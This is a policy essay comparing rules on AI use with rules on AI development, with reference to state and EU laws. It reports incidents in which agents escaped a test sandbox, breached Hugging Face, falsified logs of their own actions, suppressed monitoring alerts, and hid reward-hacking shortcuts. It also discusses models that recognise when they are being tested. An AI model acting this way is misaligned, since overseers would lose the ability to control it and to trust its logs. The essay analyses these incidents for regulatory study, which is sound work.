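OpenAI had trained the models and could read their reasoning, yet nearly two months passed between the first signs and the alert of 19 July. An ordinary operator, such as a water utility, would have neither advantage and would surely do worse.

The signs were detectable, though. OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but had not applied it to the test. OpenAI says the version it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR (2026) also found that monitoring works fairly well on current models, because the most advanced ones rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. The monitoring systems METR examined at AI companies had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them.

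Hugging Face caught the agents without access to their reasoning and without knowing whose they were, so an outsider can detect what an AI system does. A waterworks deciding whether to connect an AI system to its dosing pumps needs to know what the system is inclined to do, which is much harder to detect before the system has done it. The second premise holds for that decision, but not for everything that comes after it.

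Even after the event, an operator has to be able to trust its logs. In July the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. Whenever the investigators saw the reasoning behind an attempt, the aim was to fool the scoring program, not people. But a log that an AI system can write to is weak evidence about that system, and a rule on use could require operators to keep a log that the system can't alter.

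The second premise also supports rules on development less than it might seem to. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a model's abilities and inclinations are hardest to establish during training, when sometimes there may not yet be any fact to establish. A developer is better equipped than a waterworks to look for the danger, but it may not find it either.

### Which rules applied

Rules on use did not apply to the test in July, because OpenAI was not running a power grid or choosing among job applicants, and it had not released the main model involved to anyone. Even the strictest law on AI in infrastructure would not have changed the test.

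Rules on development did little better, at least on reporting. SB 53, the California law on frontier developers, requires them to tell the state about "critical safety incidents". According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if it happened outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably did not meet all these conditions, and that the last was the hardest to meet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

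KQED's reading seems too simple, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena were writing in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports show that some did, which strengthens the argument that OpenAI had a duty to report but does not make it conclusive. New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the same uncertainty will arise there when those laws take effect in 2027.

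SB 53 does apply inside the laboratory in one respect. If a large developer assesses the risk of catastrophe from using its own models internally, it must send the state a summary of that assessment. This requirement would fall outside the purpose of a law limited to AI in power stations and waterworks.

General law applied once there was a victim. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders to end the practices and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face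 hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

If Bonta wins, a judge may write rules on development for one company. The laws Bonta relies on do not depend on how anyone classifies the use of an AI system, so they could apply here. But the state did not sue until four months after the agents broke in.

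### Where harm can begin

There is now evidence for the fourth premise in every setting it covers. Agents caused an outage at OpenAI after getting round restrictions in training, and they harmed another company during testing. For internal deployment, Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites an October announcement by OpenAI that it had discovered agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The example of a low-risk use is Lemkin's agent, which was only writing software for a business forum.

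None of these incidents came close to the bounded or strict degree of loss of control. The agents in July were trying to score well on a test. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

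Anything worse remains hypothetical. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one way it could happen, in which a developer uses a misaligned model to build or update other models, or to monitor the developer's own cybersecurity. A fault in one model could then spread to its successors, and the system meant to detect the fault could share it. All of this could happen before the developer sold anything. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, which will usually be more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards.

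### A rule on use inside the laboratory

A defender of rules on use can reply that the argument rests on too narrow a definition of use. If developers are the first users of their own models, a legislature can regulate them as users.

Stix and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control, what those abilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. A rule based on dangerous abilities would have to wait until researchers agree. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the model's surroundings, which people can do now.

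One proposal for governing AI starts with the *deployment context*, meaning the task and its setting. An army that uses AI to transcribe old documents takes much less risk than one that uses it to choose targets. The proposal would rule out AI in some contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever its benefits.

Operators should next consider a system's *affordances*, the things it can act on or through, such as an email account or an internet connection. They should ask whether the task requires each one, and think through every action it would make possible. The office agent with a path to a utility's controllers would fail this check, regardless of how its supplier had marketed it. Finally, *permissions* determine what the system may do with its affordances. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post on it.

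Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure and the military among the high-stakes contexts. They also include AI research itself, partly because AI that speeds up AI research might make AI abilities grow very rapidly. A legislature that agreed could require anyone using AI agents for AI research to meet strict conditions on access and monitoring. OpenAI would have to comply as the operator of its own agents.

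Such a rule might well have helped in July. It could have required OpenAI to monitor its tests and to examine what the agents could reach through the internal service they shared, which had its own connection to the internet. OpenAI's response to the incident includes similar restrictions, such as more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and wider monitoring.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions have limits. OpenAI had already checked its test environment and cut off direct internet access, but the agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about, and an operator cannot withhold an affordance that it doesn't know exists. More advanced systems might also persuade people to give them greater access, and companies will be under commercial pressure to grant it anyway.

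#### Is it still use-based governance?

Whether a rule counts as a rule on use depends on the stage at which it applies. A rule on internal deployment does count, even though in practice it would fall mostly on developers. A developer that has agents write code for its next model is using AI for a purpose, and the same rule would bind a university that used the same agents for the same work. A company that trained a huge model without any help from AI would be exempt.

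Testing is a borderline case. The agents' task in July was to hack software, but OpenAI's purpose was to learn about the model. A legislature could reasonably treat tests of hacking agents as a hazardous activity and regulate anyone who runs them, including outside evaluators. Many of its requirements would then resemble rules on development.

Agents were already causing trouble inside OpenAI's systems in May, when the company was training the models and not using them for anything else. A rule that applied at that point would apply because someone was building AI, so it would be a rule on development even if the statute called it something else.

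Extending the idea of use this far would also weaken one attraction of rules on use. As Ball and Ramakrishnan note, such rules leave developers free to experiment, but a strict rule on AI research would take away much of that freedom. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies themselves than stretch the list of uses to cover what those companies do.

Even a broad rule on use would have missed Google's error, which was to apply a penalty in the wrong place. The model did not exploit an internet connection or exceed its permissions, and no limit on what it could reach would have prevented the mistake. To catch it, someone would have had to check the training process or test the model afterwards for concealed shortcuts. So the reply succeeds for internal deployment and partly for testing, but a developer can still train a dangerous tendency into a model while obeying every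 restriction on access.

### Malfunction without misalignment

Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions could outlast misalignment. They imagine a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access that a single malfunction or case of misalignment could lead to loss of control. They conclude that society would be highly unlikely to avoid loss of control forever, because nobody could rule out such a fault.

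The lack of proof doesn't show that disaster is close to inevitable. If the chance of a disastrous fault stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, one would be more likely than not within about 700 years. But if the chance began at 1 in 100 and halved every year, the chance of one ever occurring would be only about 2%. Whether disaster is close to inevitable depends on how fast people make the systems safer, compared with how fast they install more of them and give them more access. Stix and colleagues expect access to grow, which is plausible, but they don't estimate either rate.

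It is also unclear how often a pure malfunction would amount to loss of control. For example, when users asked the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 about a certain rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. A fault like that could do serious damage in a control room, but it would not stop anyone from switching the system off. The agents in July were hard to contain because they persisted, shared what they learned and looked for new routes when old ones closed, none of which a random fault does.

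The claim is more convincing for harm that continues after the AI has stopped. Stix and colleagues count a scenario as persistent if people struggle either to stop the AI or to interrupt the process it has started. A malfunction that disconnected the wrong power line could start a blackout that kept spreading after engineers had shut the system down. If 20 utilities shared the faulty model, the same malfunction could happen in many places at once. Many people would call this an accident, because the engineers would still have had control of the model by the Code's definition, but the harm to a hospital without power would be much the same.

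If Stix and colleagues are right about malfunctions, restrictions on use become more important, because a developer that had solved misalignment could still ship a model with an unknown fault. A cap like the one on the 20-megawatt battery would limit the damage from that fault.

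## What rules on development require and what they miss

A utility can limit what an AI system controls, but it cannot inspect the training that gave the system its tendencies. Rules on development assign that inspection to the developer, who can read the training records and test the model before anyone depends on it. Nearly all of these rules are less than two years old, and two of the main ones have not yet taken effect.

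### The laws as of December 2026

The European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk during the first year those duties applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

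Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

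President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary federal scheme on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

| Law | Start date | Trigger | Outside check on the developer |
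|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Training above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can examine the model |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties only with revenue above $500 million | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Same as California | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
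| Federal order | June 2026 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Government access before release, if the developer agrees |

Congress could still override the states. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Which developers the laws cover

Engineers have a rule of thumb for estimating training computation. They multiply 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic on each token. Every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations while the training software works out how to adjust it. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore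 takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California, whatever the company's revenue.

The three states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) by the developer. To cross the threshold, this developer would have to use another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on this later training, nearly twice as many as in the original run. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that such training took 10 to 20% of the total computation, which would bring the model's total to at most 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. They added that many observers expected the share to grow.

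Training compute also depends on the model's design. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb counts only those. If this model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, training it would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

#### Why computation is a weakening proxy

President Biden's administration first used the 10²⁶ figure in a 2023 order, when no model on the market had reached it. The number has no strong technical basis, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. It rests on the idea that more training computation makes a model more capable, including of doing harm.

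In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better when they reason for longer, so their abilities depend partly on the computing power used to run them, which a training threshold does not count.

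A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called *distillation*. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fiftieth of California's threshold, yet the model may be able to do much of what the large one can. New York's original act covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments dropped them.

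Even how to count the computation used in training is open to dispute. Developers use existing models to write training text for new ones, and they repeat parts of a training run when it crashes. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation for either. They expect states to give different answers, and a company close to the threshold would have good reason to prefer the answer that kept it below.

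The thresholds also cover more models every year. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10²⁶. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU faces the same problem sooner because its threshold is ten times lower. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.

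The EU can respond faster than California. The European Commission can itself change the threshold, though as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. A developer in the EU can also argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, despite the computation used to train it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

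#### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by regulating the company. Their sample statute would cover a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research or plans to spend that much in the current year. Research budgets change more slowly than training methods, and a legislator can follow a budget without understanding reinforcement learning.

They compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug company can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. In banking, regulators supervise the company itself, since bad management can make a safe product risky overnight. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and can change the model or its safeguards at any time does look more like a bank.

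A company-wide rule also covers dangers that no single model creates. Suppose a developer has carefully kept knowledge of biological weapons out of a very capable agent, but also has a much weaker model that contains a good deal of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the two together could be dangerous even if neither is dangerous alone. A model-based rule might not cover the weaker model.

The three states have adopted part of this idea. They use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but still define a frontier developer by the computation used to train its models. Revenue is also a poor substitute for spending. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and avoid the heaviest duties in all three states, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it.

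Rules based on how much a developer spends can also miss dangerous models, because a small company may distil one cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need more legislation.

Maldonado would instead define frontier models by their abilities and have a federal testing centre keep the definition up to date. This would fit the laws' purpose better than a count of operations. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that nobody yet agrees on how to measure some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and that a developer would have good reason not to look for a property that would bring it under regulation. Their objection is weaker for hacking, which testers can measure by whether the model breaks in. Spending seems the better trigger for deciding which companies to watch,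 though a regulator would still need tests to decide which of a company's models to worry about.

### Duties during training and internal use

A developer that looks for danger early may find it while the model is still easy to change. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must explain how the company decides which abilities would make a model a catastrophic risk, how it checks for them and what it does when it finds them. New York and Illinois require much the same document, although the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028, according to an Illinois General Assembly text from before the bill's final passage.

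All three states define *catastrophic risk* narrowly. The harm has to be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
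- evade the control of its developer or user.

The state laws do least at the start of training. They require a framework to cover the decisions to release a model and to use it extensively inside the company, but they don't require it to cover the decision to begin training. By contrast, the European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so its staff can ask questions before the model is finished.

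However, notifying a regulator of a training run does not let the regulator observe it. When Google applied a misplaced penalty, a model learned to hide its shortcuts, and a regulator who knew about the training run would have seen nothing wrong.

SB 53 also lets companies set their own limits. It requires a developer to define thresholds for dangerous abilities but does not specify how high they can be, so a company that set them very high and kept to them would comply. A company may also loosen its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publication at least lets critics object to the framework, and a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law.

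#### Security

Security duties are meant to prevent theft. A thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, which undoes most of the developer's other precautions. The EU requires protection against theft, and the state frameworks must describe how the company secures unreleased parameters against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". It is unclear whether a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would count as an internal party.

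Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a foreign government stealing a powerful training method, rather than a model's parameters, and using it to build its own models. The item on parameters would not cover that theft, because the method is not part of any model. They also imagine a developer quietly abolishing an internal body set up to guard against such failures. The state laws do require frameworks to describe internal governance, so the developer could break its published commitments by doing this.

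#### Internal deployment

Rules on internal deployment address the danger that a model misbehaves inside the developer's own systems, before any customer has it. The developer's framework must explain how it manages that risk, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send summaries to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer can choose that other schedule itself in California but must agree on it with the regulator in New York.

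Quarterly summaries are too slow to stop an incident. OpenAI's agents went from the first signs of trouble to the Hugging Face break-in in less than two months, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after it was over. The summaries can still show officials whether a company examines the risk seriously and whether its account changes from one quarter to the next. Officials would learn more if the laws specified what an assessment must contain.

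The rule also depends on the word "extensively", which SB 53 does not define. A developer might reasonably decide that 20 agents working on one research project do not count as extensive use, although one agent with access to the monitoring software could do more damage than 20 without it.

### Testing, incident reports and audits

Testing a model before release should catch dangerous abilities, such as hacking water utilities, before criminals can use them. The EU's rules require adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The three American states require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model, and to state how far outside evaluators took part, but none sets a standard that the model must meet.

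The federal scheme covers only hacking, but it tests models' hacking ability more directly. Government agencies are to develop classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, in order to make critical infrastructure more secure.

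The White House order separately directs the government to help small operators, including local utilities and rural hospitals, get access to security tools and, where appropriate, to the models themselves. A utility could then use a model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have anything as good. The order offers a practical benefit that California's disclosure rules do not, but a developer in a hurry can decline to take part.

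#### Incident reports

A developer's report of a failure can help others avoid similar ones. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that one has happened. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so an engineer at a utility could report a failure that the developer had not noticed.

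The warning may not reach the people who need it. If 20 utilities share a model and its developer reports a critical incident at one of them, none of the three states requires anybody to tell the other 19. The reports are exempt from public records laws. California may pass them to the federal government and to state agencies, and must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. AGORA's text does not mention utilities as possible recipients. A duty to warn other operators of the same model would do more to prevent common-cause failures than publishing yearly totals.

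#### Outside audits

Audits are meant to catch a company that publishes a good framework but does not follow it. Of the three states, only Illinois requires them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. From 1 January 2028, large developers there will have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving them.

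In the same text from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls.

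Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Illinois will test that claim, at least for whether companies follow their own procedures. If a company's framework promises 12 tests, an auditor can establish that the company ran them, but the company could pass the audit even if they were the wrong tests. The EU can go further, because the AI Office can commission independent evaluations of the model itself, with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

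### Power to delay or stop

A developer may find a serious problem halfway through training and carry on because a rival is about to release its own model. Only somebody with the power to delay the work can prevent that, and few governments have that power.

The EU comes closest, since the European Commission can require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. California's SB 53 contains no such power. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the state's legislators left out the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals such as SB 1047. The federal order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

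The disclosure rule in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* works as a registration requirement. It forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the listed contents of that statement are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The regulator can ask for more, although nothing on the list concerns whether the model is safe.

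The penalties differ greatly. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power the states lack. The bill would also override state AI laws, which could end Illinois's audits.

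For now, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

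A legislature that wanted to slow the whole field would have to bind every frontier developer and probably restrict research as well as large training runs. No law in force tries to do this. A more modest rule could require each developer to wait before using a new model for research into more capable AI, giving the developer time to study the model first.

### What a compliant developer can still miss

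Suppose a developer obeys all these laws, and the water utility then uses the developer's model to recommend chlorine doses. After a storm, the model recommends far too little, the staff follow its advice and 60 people die. Under the state laws, the developer probably never had to assess this risk. The death toll is high enough, but the deaths resulted from a mistaken recommendation, not from the model helping with a weapon, committing an act that would be a crime such as murder, or evading control.

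The findings at the start of SB 53 mention malfunctions as a source of catastrophe, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of them. The EU's Code of Practice is similarly narrow. Maldonado reports that it concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

A broader definition would help only up to a point, because developers cannot foresee every setting. Suppose there are 50 kinds of waterworks, 20 arrangements of sensors and 10 sets of connected equipment, which makes 10,000 combinations. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 trials without a failure for each combination to support a failure rate below 1 in 100, or about 3 million trials. A large developer might be able to simulate that many, but it would first have to identify the right combinations. The trials would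 also cover only water systems, and no utility should accept a failure rate as high as 1 in 100.

The developer can pass on what it does know about a model. State law requires it to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The EU requires it to give technical documentation to companies that build products on the model, so that they understand the model's abilities and can meet their own duties.

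#### Models that recognise tests

Tests are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Some developers have reported signs of models detecting tests in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety tests.

A model that recognises a test may behave just as well elsewhere, but its good behaviour on that test is weaker evidence that it will. Suppose a model passes 300 tests without a failure, but recognises nine in ten of them and always behaves well on those. Then only about 30 of the tests are evidence of its conduct in real use, and they support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100. The testers would not know which 30 to count. If the model recognised every test, the clean record would be no evidence of how it behaves when it detects no test.

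Tests remain useful for ordinary mistakes such as the chlorine problem, because a model that knows it is being tested still cannot correct an error it does not know it is making. They are least reliable for misalignment, which is one of the main reasons for having rules on development. Monitoring a model during real internal work avoids part of this difficulty, provided the model cannot also evade the monitors.

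#### Released parameters

Once people can download a model, most of the developer's continuing duties have much less effect. The security rules in the state laws protect only unreleased parameters. The developer cannot watch how people use their copies, and it learns of an incident only if somebody reports it. The European Commission can order a correction, but the developer cannot install it on other people's computers. If 5,000 operators had downloaded a faulty model and 90% replaced it promptly, 500 would still be running the faulty version, and the developer might not know who they were.

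Users can also train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, so tests of the original may be a poor guide to the versions in circulation. A careful developer would test how the model behaves after someone has tried to remove the safeguards. One advantage for a utility is that a downloaded model stays the same until the utility changes it. With a downloaded model, the fault-report system that broke when the developer switched from "urgent" to "high priority" would have kept working.

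#### A sound model in a badly built system

A developer may do everything right and still have no influence over how its model is connected to a plant's equipment. Suppose an engineer at a waterworks swaps the chlorine sensors of two tanks. The first tank has too little chlorine and the second has plenty, but the model receives the readings reversed. Its recommendation to lower the dose in the first tank is correct for those readings, but following it makes the shortage there worse.

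The engineer could have found this in a few minutes by adding a little chlorine to one tank and watching which reading changed. Neither an evaluation of the model nor an audit of the company that trained it would have revealed it.

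## The case for regulating uses alone

People who would regulate only the uses of AI are thinking of cases like the swapped chlorine sensors, where a rule on use could have made someone at the waterworks check the wiring. Four premises support their position: that harm depends on context, that existing law already punishes harmful uses, that duties on developers fall hardest on small companies and open models, and that no country can control development worldwide. Several people who defend one of these premises also want some duties on developers.

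### Harm depends on context

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. In their own small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to the recipient. But the text of a phishing email can be ordinary. It might remind somebody of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences are ones that already exist outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

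They see the same problem with disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false posts did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could therefore still be very useful to a propagandist.

In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, just as the developer of a web browser or word processor cannot. He therefore favored regulating applications in high-risk areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

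A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies the premise to AI agents. To certify an agent before release, a regulator would have to predict what it might do with tools nobody has invented yet. The commentary recommends evaluating agents continuously in real use, much as governments regulate driving and medicine.

The premise is largely right about misuse, and OpenAI's finding that a model's surroundings could change its rate of attempted hacking more than a hundredfold suggests that it applies more widely. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and expected, with good reason, that their argument would apply less strongly to accidents. A model that writes a phishing email lacks information about how the email will be used, whereas a dosing model may have all the readings it needs and still recommend too little chlorine after a storm. Better surroundings can limit the damage, but the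 fault will be present at every waterworks that installs the model.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some measures in the model, as exceptions to their argument. They want developers to train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful however it is used.

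People who accept the premise disagree about what follows from it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that safety often belongs to the systems and processes around a model. But they expect that mainly the frontier developers themselves will build and control the most widely used of those systems, so they conclude that the law should regulate those companies. In their view, the importance of context is a reason not to judge models in isolation, but it doesn't justify leaving developers unregulated.

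### Existing law already punishes harmful uses

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislatures do not respond by writing rules for hammer manufacturers. Perault argues that laws on fraud, civil rights, unfair trade and competition similarly already apply to people who break them with AI. Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies and so has a stake in how governments regulate them.

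Perault also appeals to the history of the internet. American law left alone the protocols behind websites and email, and held people responsible for what they did with those protocols. Perault would spend public money on training prosecutors to handle AI cases and on helping agencies share information, and accepts that new laws may be necessary if they address risks for which there is evidence and their benefits exceed their costs.

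Some libertarians want the government to do less. According to Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, writers such as Adam Thierer would limit its role to enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself.

The hammer comparison leaves out product liability. If a badly made head flies off and injures someone, the victim can sue the manufacturer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings still applies when AI serves purely as a tool. Existing law therefore already places some duties on makers. In some industries those duties apply before anything goes wrong, as when governments approve drugs and certify aircraft designs.

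#### Ten thousand frauds a day

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that governments should enforce existing law against people who misuse AI, but thinks this is not enough. Ball imagines criminals using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law covers only uses, the police have to respond to each fraud, while the model's developer may face no consequences and has little reason to prevent the next 10,000.

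If each case took an investigator 20 hours, one day's frauds would take 200,000 hours, or a full working day for 25,000 investigators. If the developer could recognise the pattern and block 99% of the frauds, 250 investigators would be enough. Ball considers it unjust to leave the whole cost of such crime to taxpayers.

The example is less persuasive if a single gang commits all 10,000 frauds, because arresting its members might stop the fraud. It is more persuasive if thousands of unconnected people misuse the same model, or if the culprits live where the police cannot reach them.

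Although the model in their phishing example can't recognise the frauds, Narayanan and Kapoor think a company that hosts a model can detect misuse far more easily than the model can. The company can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and can check who was behind a scam after it comes to light. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Many hosts are also developers, so Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known defenders of the premise about context, support a duty that would often fall on developers.

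#### When nobody intended the harm

Existing law is harder to enforce when an AI agent causes harm that nobody wanted. Before writing about the 10,000 frauds, Ball had argued that courts could handle such cases too. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes adapting agency law, the rules that courts have developed over centuries for people who act on behalf of others.

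Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a flight. The user would normally be responsible for what the agent does, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does at work. But if the agent kidnapped an airline executive's son and demanded a ticket as ransom, it would have gone far beyond its task, and a court or arbitrator would decide whether the user or the developer was liable. There is plenty of precedent for less dramatic cases, such as an employee who causes a car accident after stopping to buy a lottery ticket.

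Judges can adapt such rules to situations that no legislator foresaw, which is a strength of relying on existing law. Yao explains that AI agents may still cause trouble for judges, because the harm may result from steps that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. For example, if the dosing system at a waterworks poisoned people, the utility could blame the model and the developer could blame the way the utility had used it. A court could divide the damages between them, but perhaps only years after the deaths.

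Criminal law is even less suited to malfunctions, because it usually requires someone to have had a guilty mind. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting criminal misuse of AI. As the news site Forkast points out, the order assumes that a human controls the AI agent.

The threat of a lawsuit can encourage care in advance, and Ball expects existing liability to have this effect on companies that use AI. The threat is weaker when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. A start-up with $50 million in assets and no insurance could lose at most $50 million if its model did $1 billion of damage, or 5% of the cost.

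### Duties on developers burden small firms and open models

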